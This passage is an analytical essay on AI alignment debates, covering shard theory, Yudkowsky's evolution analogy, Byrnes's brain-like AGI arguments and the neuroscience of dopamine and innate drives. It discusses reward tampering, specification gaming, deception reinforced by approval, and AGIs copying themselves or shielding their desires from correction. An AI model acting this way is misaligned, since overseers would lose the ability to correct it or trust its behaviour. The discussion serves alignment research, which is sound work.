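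Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that Google's Nested Learning method probably just made models forget a little less. People still had to prepare the training data, and Google had not tested whether its model could pick up new skills in real settings. The model had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models have. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks the search for continual learning is a distraction, because he expects larger systems with long contexts to become indistinguishable from people who learn.

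Lambert's route would let developers test a frozen model and know that the same weights will be in use afterwards, a safety advantage that the other routes give up. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that if a model keeps learning after deployment, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. A continual learner built on a language model might behave well at first, but its developers would have to keep checking whether it still did.

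## The view that a reward function does not fix an agent's goals

Byrnes, Silver and LeCun disagree about whether anyone can write a good reward function, but all three expect the reward function to determine what the agent wants. Two groups of AI safety researchers doubt this. Shard theorists think decent values can develop from a crude reward, while Yudkowsky and others think an agent could train on a well-chosen reward and still end up caring about something else. Byrnes's position lies between these two.

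### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and Pope was a doctoral student in computer science. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time the person acquires a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends. A person's values are the whole collection of their shards, which compete over plans somewhat like bidders at an auction.

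In an essay from the same year, Turner argued that reward is not what a trained agent is trying to get. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learned that it could press the button itself, doing so would only strengthen its tendency to press the button. A clever robot that cares about clearing up rubbish would foresee that it would clear up less afterwards, so it would leave the button alone.

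Textbooks prove that certain algorithms converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward, and Turner thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from these proofs. Suppose that a drug worth 1,000 points is 50 steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the drug's value has spread back to where the agent is now, it comes to 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 5 points, so the agent will go for the drug unless it has something better to do. But the value only spreads back if the agent explores widely enough to try the drug, and an agent that really tried everything would soon destroy itself.

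Turner therefore advises designers to use reward to strengthen good thinking when it occurs, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize. Turner also advises keeping the button out of the agent's reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do. On this view the reward can be quite crude, because it has to arrive at the right moments but needn't correctly score everything a superintelligence could bring about.

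Turner was writing mainly about model-free methods, which adjust the policy without planning. He expected the answer to depend on how much an agent searches before it acts. Critics replied that people plan their important decisions and AlphaZero plans its moves, and that the essay therefore leaves out the agents that matter most. In the design Byrnes has in mind, though, the planner would still use its learned critic to judge the button, so Turner could be right that it wouldn't pursue reward for its own sake.

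Turner has since said he never meant to deny specification gaming. A model that writes the expected answers into a program, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well, and it can do that without any interest in the score. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, had no concept of reward. Turner claims only that agents won't mainly seek the reward signal itself, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in just 8 of 33,000 trials. He is now less confident about language models, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen their thoughts about it. None of this conflicts much with Byrnes, whose main worry is specification gaming.

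The more hopeful part of shard theory, that good values can grow from crude rewards, is harder to defend. One commenter pointed out that people sometimes approve of an agent's behaviour because it has deceived them, and their approval then strengthens the deception. Turner replied that if shard theory is true of people, growth from crude rewards is the only process known to have produced human values. Anyone who says it can't work for AI has to explain why it worked for us. Byrnes attributes it to people's innate social drives.

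It is also uncertain how well the theory fits people. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs. But the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make people's values depend less on the situations in which they learned them.

### Whether upbringing can make up for a poor reward

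If values grow out of experience, designers might be able to raise an AI well even with a mediocre reward function. A reader of Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) suggested teaching an AI as we teach children, since even gene editing couldn't guarantee that a baby would become the next Nelson Mandela. Byrnes agreed that an agent's goals depend on its surroundings as well as its reward function, and that designers would have to plan the two together. But he thinks a good environment can't make up for a bad enough reward function, and that every reward function in the reinforcement learning literature so far would be that bad for an AGI.

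He thinks people keep learning from their innate reward function throughout life, and in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) he cites studies of heredity as evidence. The studies suggest that the effects of parenting, short of abuse or neglect, fade when the child grows up. Adults also change their minds in large numbers, as many Americans did about gay marriage.

He thinks parents have so little influence partly because they control so little of the child's reward. They might praise a child a few times a day. The praise may follow bad behaviour they didn't notice, and the child may not enjoy it. But a child who enjoys defiant thoughts gets an internal reward for those thoughts, perhaps 3,000 times a day.

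This evidence has limits. Byrnes accepts that childhood phobias and regional accents can last, and that an identical twin of Mandela who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. A commenter added that a person can explore only a small part of what might be rewarding, so an early direction can last a lifetime even if nothing prevents a change. The studies also compare only children, who all have human innate drives. They suggest that ordinary differences in parenting matter less than people assume, but they can't show how an excellent upbringing would affect an agent with very strange drives.

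### The lesson from evolution

Yudkowsky begins with natural selection, which favoured only inclusive genetic fitness in our ancestors. An organism's inclusive fitness is roughly its success at passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. Yet people don't pursue genetic fitness for its own sake. They want sex, and contraception lets them have it without children. They also want sugar, salt and fat, and ice cream combines more of these than any food their ancestors could find. Yudkowsky concludes that an external process that optimizes for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else.

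He expects gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights, to produce even stranger results, because natural selection had to encode everything in a small genome, which favoured simple solutions, while gradient descent has much more room. If he is right, a more exact reward function wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to make an agent care about what the function measures. He suspects that doing so may require something other than training huge networks that nobody understands.

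Turner appeals to the same history, arguing that selection for fitness didn't produce people who want fitness, so selection for reward needn't produce agents that want reward. He and Yudkowsky agree that a training signal doesn't automatically become a goal. But Turner sees this as an opportunity to develop other, better goals through training, while Yudkowsky thinks nobody can control which goals it produces.

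Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent in 2023, thinks the analogy with evolution compares the wrong things. Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and its reward circuits. It can't directly change what a person has learned, and every baby starts learning anew. The people who lived before and after contraception are two sets of learners with different experience, so comparing them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its situation changes. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on what a network has learned. Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, whereas an AI will probably have a concept of human values during training.

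Pope argues that people who eat ice cream come to want more of it because the brain's reward circuits respond strongly to it. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions, but grants that this is hard when the reward function is itself a trained network whose exact behaviour they don't know.

This is a good reply to the analogy, but it makes the reward function more important. On Pope's account, people want ice cream because their innate reward function scores it highly. A designer who had written that function to encourage healthy eating would call the result specification gaming.

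Byrnes reads the analogy similarly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he counts two steps between natural selection and human behaviour. Natural selection produced innate drives over many generations, and those drives shape each person's desires over a lifetime. Programmers will choose an AGI's drives directly, so only the second step remains. They can also think about a drive before they install it, which natural selection couldn't do. Byrnes claims only that one step is "probably better" than two.

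### Where reward stops correcting the agent

CoinRun is better evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion than evolution is, because the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal. But that agent had finished training when the researchers tested it. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning, so that whenever it acts on a mistaken estimate, the reward it receives will correct the critic.

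Suppose the critic assigns a value of 10 to an action that earns 0, while another action reliably earns 4. If each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the truth, it falls to 9, then to 8.1, and after nine attempts to about 3.9. The agent then switches to the other action. Now suppose the critic instead assigns −5 to an action that would earn 10. The agent avoids the action, so nothing corrects the estimate. In general, an agent that acts on its estimates corrects those that are too high, but it may never correct those that are too low.

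According to Byrnes, this kind of correction can't be relied on in two situations. One is when the agent takes an irreversible action. If it rewrites its own reward function, builds a new AGI or sends a copy of itself to another computer, a correction to the critic comes too late. The tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues trained learned to leave enough trees standing only after it had cleared nearly all of them, but the lesson was still useful because the trees could grow back.

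The other is "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids an experience because it foresees that the experience would change what it wants. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted. His innate reward function might rate cigarettes highly, but that can't make him want them if he never tries one. Curiosity could lead an agent to fill an accidental gap in its experience, but people who understand addiction have a reason to refuse addictive drugs even when they're curious.

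An AGI that already cares about people could use this kind of avoidance to protect its good desires from a flawed reward function, and an AGI with harmful desires could protect them in the same way. Either AGI would also have methods that people lack, such as changing its own learning rate or inspecting each update to its desires before the update takes effect.

Byrnes expects most AGIs to have a reason to do this, because an agent that cares about the distant future will usually get more of what it wants if it keeps wanting it. He gives the example of a man running a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war, who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is because he would then give up the campaign. Still, people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older, so Byrnes considers this a very strong default but not a certainty. One commenter doubted that the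 human example would carry over to a far more capable AGI, since ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

Turner's robot, which leaves the reward button alone, behaves the same way. Turner and Byrnes largely agree about what a thoughtful agent would do in that situation, but Byrnes treats such cases as exceptions to a general process of correction. That seems reasonable for people, who can't easily stop their desires from changing. But an AGI that could edit itself might need only one such exception to freeze its desires. The reward function would then have to produce acceptable desires before the agent could freeze them, because improving the reward function afterwards would make no difference.

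### Shaping desires too little or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes divides a brain-like AGI's learning into two processes. In the first, the agent learns about the world and finds plans. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, for example, doesn't change your desires. The second process changes desires to fit the reward function, as when you enjoy a new activity and want to do it again. If it continues long enough, it tends to make the agent's desires match the reward function's errors too.

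Even a small error can matter a great deal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, write that reward functions are rarely perfect and often combine what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel, which ends the task. Its designer believes that a charged robot is more reliable, so it also earns 0.02 points for every step it spends at the charger. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the charger forever is worth:

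0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 points

Leaving to make the delivery is worth at most 1 point. If the robot's desires closely match its reward function, it will never leave. If it learned early on to like delivering parcels and then stopped updating its desires, it would keep delivering them.

Byrnes therefore attributes goal misgeneralization to an agent's desires not updating, and specification gaming to updates that make those desires worse. Reducing one problem can increase the other. A commenter warned that there may be no safe middle ground, because an agent can have both problems at once.

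The simplest remedy would be to switch off the second process after a fixed time. Statisticians often stop training a model early because they expect it to learn the real pattern first and the noise later. Byrnes doubts that good desires come first in the same way. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require understanding what other people believe. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught" first, because people show their annoyance when they catch it, and stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire.

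He is more hopeful about blocking only certain updates. He thinks human social drives partly work this way, and his later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* examines these drives as a model for AGI.

Any method that limits updates makes the agent harder to predict, since its desires may depend even on the random numbers used to start its training. If an agent's desires closely match its reward function, people can at least read the function and ask what would score well. Some safety proposals also require a close match. For example, a comment on *Reward Function Design* describes a method for making an AI accept shutdown that works only if the AI really optimizes its reward.

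Byrnes considers this unpredictability minor compared with the problem of an agent having to apply an old desire to something new. Suppose designers give an AGI a permanent desire for human flourishing. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and eventually the AGI will consider an action that fits some of them and conflicts with others. Talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith is a familiar example, and new technology could produce much stranger ones.

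People faced with such a case would think about it from several angles and see how they felt. In Byrnes's view, this means repeatedly consulting their innate social drives. An AGI without those drives would have to rely on the concept alone. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the concept with new ones that it didn't care about. He thinks people overlook this danger because "flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether something new counts as flourishing, they are also asking whether they approve of it, so the concept always seems to give the right answer.

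A reader objected that Claude already reasons well about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, and that much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning. The reader's example was utilitarianism, which innate instincts alone would not have produced. Byrnes had already answered part of this by arguing that strange scenarios aren't really new to a language model, because internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. But he conceded that he might have been thinking about the "flourishing" argument wrongly. Researchers also disagree about how bad these failures would be, and Byrnes admits that he expects blatant ones because of "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

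How exact the reward function must be therefore depends on how long it keeps shaping the agent's desires. If the shaping never stops, every loophole the agent can find matters. If it stops at some point, the reward function can contain loopholes that the agent has not yet learned to want to exploit, but the desires already produced must still make sense in a very different world.

### Reading and editing the critic

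Designers might also try to change an agent's desires without going through the reward function. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Herd proposes reading and editing the critic directly. He thinks part of the human brain acts as a critic and may assign value even to abstractions such as freedom. If an AI had a similar component, people could ask it to think about helping humans get what they want, then press a "set value to max" button. This would strengthen the connections from whatever concepts were active at that moment to the critic. Herd acknowledges that designers would still have to decide what they wanted and find the right concepts, and that the AI's values might change later.

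One commenter answered with the example of heroin, which they don't want even though it would strongly excite their reward system. They argued that this refusal comes from a lifetime of learning and is stored in the actor, so someone who examined only the reward circuitry would misread the person's values. Herd replied that the critic does control decisions when people think ahead, because it also evaluates the consequences they imagine, such as withdrawal and a ruined life.

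Suppose the critic assigns 10 points to taking heroin and −30 to the life that follows. The whole plan scores −20, so the person refuses. But if the person doesn't think of the consequences, the plan scores 10.

This disagreement is partly about words. The commenter's "critic" includes the innate reward function, which would score heroin highly, while a learned critic can give it a low score. But Herd's reply also shows why reading the critic isn't enough. Even if designers knew how it scored every thought, they would still need to know which thoughts the agent would have when making a decision. Habits can bypass the critic, and in CoinRun the actor and the critic had learned different goals. The critic should reveal more about an agent that plans, since it scores the plans, though not everything.

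Byrnes makes a similar proposal in *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023). Designers would find the concept of human flourishing in the AGI's world model, edit the critic so that the AGI desires it very strongly, and prevent later updates from weakening that desire or creating an equally strong competing one. He doesn't expect the AGI to fool itself into believing that people are flourishing. If you love the moon and a villain threatens to blow it up, you won't tape a paper circle to your ceiling and persuade yourself that it's the moon, because you would be judging that plan by your current desire to save the real moon.

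It would be harder to know whether the designers had found the right concept. The neurons they identified might represent a person saying "human flourishing", perhaps only in a YouTube video. The plan reduces the need for an exact reward function, but the designers must identify a concept exactly, and it has to stay suitable as the AGI learns. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this since 2023.

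Designers also can't attach value to a concept before the AGI has learned it, and Herd notes that it isn't easy to keep control of an AI while it learns that much about the world.

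## Whether the brain runs on an innate reward function

Byrnes thinks a good upbringing works for children because they are born with social drives. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he claims that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

There is good evidence that brains learn from errors in predicting reward, and that innate rules determine some of what counts as rewarding. The evidence that those rules account for compassion is much weaker.

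### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release in areas involved in motivation and action. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice.

At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing rate dropped well below normal at the moment when the juice should have come.

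The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 before training, because the monkey predicts no reward. After training, the light raises the predicted return from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives, or 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

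Other evidence connects dopamine with learning from reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, and often prefer this to food or sex. Rats on drugs that block dopamine receptors take longer to learn to press a bar for food.

But the formula takes the reward r as given. The recordings are evidence about how the brain uses a reward signal, and Schultz and colleagues assume that the dopamine neurons receive that signal from elsewhere. Byrnes's argument is about the part of the brain that computes r, so he needs a different kind of evidence.

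### A sudden taste for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, taught rats to dislike a metal lever. Each time the lever slid out of the wall, with a distinctive sound, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and rats normally find it disgusting. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. Touching the levers did not change what the rats received, but they still nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

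After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers again, without squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, but treated the other two levers as before.

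The researchers gave the rats salt water again only after this. The rats now stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, as they do for tastes they like, about 40 times as often as before. Several days later, when their sodium levels had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water since.

A simple model-free learner, unlike the rats, would at first have backed away from the lever. Suppose that training had given the lever a value of −2. Temporal-difference learning changes that value only in response to new experience, and the rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so the value would still be −2. The learner would come to approach the lever only gradually, as squirts of salt turned out to be pleasant.

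Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have used a model. The lever made them expect salt in particular, and their brains then evaluated salt according to what their bodies needed. But a model built only from experience would also have assigned salt the wrong value, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of such strong salt, so the new value had to come from something other than experience.

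This is the experiment's best evidence for Byrnes's view. The rats had never been short of salt, so they couldn't have learned that salt is good for a body that lacks it. Some innate rule must have connected the shortage to the taste. Wild animals often run short of salt, so it makes sense that such a rule would evolve. The experiment can't show whether innate rules for friendship or fairness evolved too.

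The result is weaker evidence that the brain plans with a model of the world. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, reproduced it in a simulated learner that has no such model. Their learner keeps a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each value by the body's current need:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Each Vᵢ comes from ordinary temporal-difference learning about one kind of reward, such as salt or sugar. The weight mᵢ measures how good or bad that reward currently is for the animal. Suppose the lever predicts 1 unit of salt, so its salt value is 1. With normal sodium levels the weight might be −2, making the lever's total value −2. If a shortage changes the weight to 3, the lever's value becomes 3 immediately, without any new learning.

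The formula resembles LeCun's weighted sum of drives, except that the body sets the weights. It works only if the animal tracks salt separately even while salt is useless to it, and Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution hardwired this tracking. So both explanations of the experiment need something innate.

Their theory also predicts that individual dopamine neurons will respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. They knew of only one published data set that could test this, with 19 neurons from one monkey that received either juice or banana. Some neurons responded more strongly to signs of juice and others to signs of banana, but the researchers describe this result as preliminary.

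The dopamine signal changes with the state of the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats were less active than normal when the rats tasted salt. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained male rats to associate a cue with food and then let them eat their fill. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine, before the rats could learn that the food had become less rewarding.

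A reward function can therefore depend on hidden variables, and a change in one of them can immediately reverse what an agent wants. Someone who had tested the rats only while they were on a normal diet would have concluded that they hated the salt lever. Designers could make the same mistake with an AI whose reward depends on its internal state.

### Circuits for hunger, pain and company

Byrnes compares the innate rules in the hypothalamus and brainstem to what programmers call business logic, code that carries out specific practical requirements. A tax program, for example, might attach an extra form if the company is in California. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he gives hunger as a biological example. When an animal is undernourished, he writes, these circuits make it feel hungry, start rewarding it for getting food, slow its growth, and reduce its fertility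 and its sensitivity to pain. Reduced sensitivity to pain makes sense because a starving animal with a sore leg still has to look for food.

Thirst has a similar mechanism. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating particular neurons in the hypothalamus made animals drink within seconds, even though they had already drunk their fill. This supports the idea of built-in drives more directly than recordings of neural activity do, because the experimenters caused the behaviour by stimulating the neurons.

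An innate rule also needs innate senses, as when a mouse runs from a dark shape overhead. Byrnes points out that taste signals reach the brainstem as well as the cortex, and that the brainstem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus, which works alongside the visual cortex. He finds the same arrangement in fruit flies, where smell signals go to both the mushroom body, a learning centre, and the lateral horn.

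Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch, and thinks both kinds of part are ancient. His division differs from the triune brain theory, popular in the 1970s, which describes a reptilian brain at the bottom, a limbic system around it and a rational neocortex on top. Byrnes agrees that this theory is rubbish, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three supposed layers.

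Adam Marblestone argues for Byrnes's theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He was already sympathetic, having proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that a general-purpose learner could start with a fairly simple and repetitive structure, whereas a set of specific instincts needs a lot of custom machinery.

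This fits the theory, but counting cell types doesn't show what the cells do. Some of them may control breathing, hormones or reflexes and have nothing to do with reward.

Marblestone's examples of social circuits are more relevant. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant, so a lonely mouse looks for company and interacts more when it finds it. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These studies support an innate drive for company, at least in mice. But a mouse can want company without caring how the other mouse feels, so the studies are only indirect evidence about compassion.

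Human social feelings also depend on learned concepts. Marblestone imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, so it is hard to see how it could trigger shame at the right time. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", which learn to predict the innate circuits' reactions from a person's thoughts. If certain thoughts have often come just before an innate reaction, similar thoughts can later trigger it.

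Songbirds show that a reward signal can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the remembered song or moves further away from it. When the bird sings to a mate, these error signals are much weaker, so it performs the song without changing it. Marblestone takes this as an example of an innate drive that uses learned information, as Byrnes's theory requires.

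Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### How much code kindness would take

Byrnes guesses that dozens to hundreds of lines of Python would be enough to specify the innate drives behind human compassion and respect for norms. That estimate excludes the learning algorithm and everything a person learns from experience.

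We can't infer much about this from the size of the genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. A hundred 40-character lines of code would take up 4 kilobytes, so almost 200,000 such programs would fit. The genome's size is consistent with the estimate, but also with much larger ones.

A better reason to expect a short program is that innate rules have to be crude. In *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much*, Byrnes argues that no genetic mechanism could be specific enough to make people want social status in particular. If he is right, complicated adult motives must come from simpler drives combined with learning.

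Byrnes also sketches what part of the program might look like. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he looks for "legible pseudocode", a readable outline of a program, that would fit everyday behaviour, evolution and the brain's wiring. His sketch begins with simple detectors for faces, voices and the way people walk. These turn on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person", and learned predictors let the same signal turn on when that person is only imagined or remembered. He then tries to explain sympathy and the wish for approval with a few more steps.

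Byrnes considers the first parts of this rock-solid, but calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons carry the signal for thinking of another person, though he guesses they are in the hypothalamus.

The number of lines also depends on what the programmer can take for granted. A program might contain the single line "if a face is in view", but a newborn's brain needs a circuit to check that condition. Marblestone suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each with a matching signal from the innate circuits. Most of them presumably have nothing to do with kindness, but if even a tenth did, a few hundred lines might not be enough.

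Even if the program is short, it could be very hard to find. If each line of a 100-line program could be any of 1,000 plausible instructions, there would be 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible programs. Evidence from the brain could narrow the search greatly, which is why Byrnes studies the hypothalamus. His estimate gives some reason to hope that researchers could understand the solution once they had it, but it is little help in predicting how long the search will take.

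### Other things dopamine may teach

Since the 1990s, researchers have found that dopamine carries more than one kind of information. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, review theories in which dopamine reflects how surprising an event is, regardless of whether the surprise is good or bad. Such a signal could help an animal learn how the world works.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats during a task called sensory preconditioning. In this task, an animal first learns that one neutral cue follows another, and only later learns that one of them predicts food. Dopamine tracked the rats' errors in predicting both neutral cues and reward.

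This is a problem for anyone who thinks dopamine is only a reward-prediction error. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, because the agent he describes also has to learn a model of the world, which would need to include things that have no value yet.

A different finding could matter more to him. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that dopamine teaches animals through action-prediction errors, which measure the difference between what an animal does and what it was likely to do. Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction 70 per cent of the time. If it turns left again, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the probability of turning left rises to 0.73. The mouse becomes more likely to turn left whether or not it finds food there.

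If so, repetition can strengthen a habit that no longer earns any reward. Trainers might then be able to give a brain-like AGI good habits by repeatedly guiding it through good behaviour. That would weaken Byrnes's claim that everything the agent wants comes from its reward function, at least if a habit counts as a want. But an agent that plans can override its habits, as people do when they take a new route to work. Something other than habit also has to determine which actions the agent tries first.

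In another theory, retrospective causal learning, the animal starts from a reward and works out what tended to come before it, instead of using a cue to predict future reward. If a light came on before 90 per cent of rewards but was on at only 10 per cent of moments overall, the difference, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, suggests that the light is connected to the reward. If this theory is right, the temporal-difference formula is the wrong description of dopamine. But the animal would still need something innate to pick out events worth explaining, such as getting juice.

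Active inference goes further and does without a separate reward signal. On this theory, the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. A person's body in effect expects a temperature of about 37 degrees, so when they get cold, they shiver or look for a blanket. The specification problem would return in a different form for an engineer who built an AI on this principle, because they would have to choose its initial expectations instead of a reward function. An AI that expected its bank balance to grow could be as dangerous as one that was rewarded for increasing it.

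The neuroscientist Eli Sennesh and the active inference researcher Maxwell Ramstead have proposed an account of feeling based on taxis, which is movement towards or away from something, as when a worm crawls towards the smell of food. On this account, feeling good or bad has more to do with steering than with adding up a score. That could change what a designer has to specify, but the task might not be easier, because the designer would still have to decide which direction counts as better.

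### What counts as reinforcement learning

In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a reader asked Byrnes why neuroscientists believe that the brain uses reinforcement learning. He answered that the claim is "definitely controversial" and that much of the controversy is about the definition. He said that the brain does use reinforcement learning if the term covers anything that follows the law of effect, the old psychological principle that animals repeat actions with satisfying results, but not if it means the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name.

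The broad definition of reinforcement learning includes almost everything with nerves. In one experiment that Byrnes quoted, researchers used legs severed from different insects. They shocked one leg whenever it extended far enough to touch salt water, and gave a second leg the same shocks regardless of its position. The first leg learned to stay bent, while the second stayed bent much less. If a severed leg can do reinforcement learning, we learn very little about what an AGI would want by calling the brain a reinforcement learner.

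Byrnes has also discussed the term "reinforcement learning" with Sennesh. According to Byrnes's notes, Sennesh dislikes the term because it suggests that reward is something in the environment instead of a signal that the brain produces, and that the brain maximizes an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes prefers to keep the term because, if an algorithm like the brain's appeared on GitHub, AI researchers would call it reinforcement learning and put it in their textbooks.

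The first objection is mainly about words, since Byrnes also locates the reward function inside the brain. The second could affect his conclusions, because his arguments about ruthlessness concern agents that look for whatever scores best. If people don't maximize a sum of rewards, a brain-like AGI might not either, and results about ideal maximizers might not apply to it.

It would help to replace the label "innate reward function" with a narrower claim, that circuits which experience changes very little determine what an animal finds rewarding. Researchers can test this by switching a circuit on or off and checking whether the animal wants something different, which is roughly what the thirst experiment does. To test kindness, they would have to find the relevant cells in a social animal, silence them, and check whether it stopped caring about its companions while its intelligence stayed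 the same.

### Which findings the AI argument needs

Byrnes's argument would mostly hold even if he were wrong about dopamine. It depends on the brain learning from some innate evaluation, but that evaluation doesn't have to enter a temporal-difference formula. It could also lie partly outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, and kindness could take ten thousand lines of code instead of a hundred, though the longer code would be harder to copy.

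He could also accept Millidge's explanation of the salt experiment and agree that the rats didn't plan. He would then need other evidence that brains plan with a model of the world, but everyday human behaviour provides plenty, since people plan holidays and careers they have never tried.

It would matter more if the brain did not learn from reward in any useful sense. Byrnes would then lose his main reason for expecting AGI to be a reinforcement learner, but his warning about what would happen if somebody built one would still apply.

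His argument depends most on its least supported claim, that human kindness comes from innate social drives. If children instead became kind mainly through general intelligence and a good upbringing, an AGI might become kind in the same way, and its programmers might need only a much cruder reward function. The mouse studies make innate social drives plausible, and it would be surprising if humans had none. But nobody has shown how much of the difference between a kind person and a ruthless one those drives explain.

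## Whether today's language models get their competence from imitation or from reward

Byrnes thinks language models usually do what people mean because they learned to act by imitating people. If he is right, specification gaming should get worse as training relies more on reward, a prediction that doesn't depend on neuroscience. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

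### The 99 per cent estimate

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes asks why an AI produced an output that forms part of a skilful plan. For a language model of mid-2025, he says, 99 per cent of the answer is that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances, and the other 1 per cent is everything developers do after pretraining. For a brain-like AGI, 99 per cent of the answer would be that the output belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out, and what it wants would come from reward.

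He supports the figure with a "somewhat-made-up" example in which a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. He guesses how likely the model is to get it right at each stage of training. We can measure each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success, or in percentage points.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
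| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 0.1 |
| After RLHF | 1% | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 29 |

Pretraining provides 156.1 of the 164.4 bits, or 95 per cent, a little less than Byrnes's 99 per cent, which he offers only as a guess. Measured in percentage points, however, RLVR provides 29 of the 30. Someone who needs a proof would prefer the second measure, since a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless unless its answers are easy to check.

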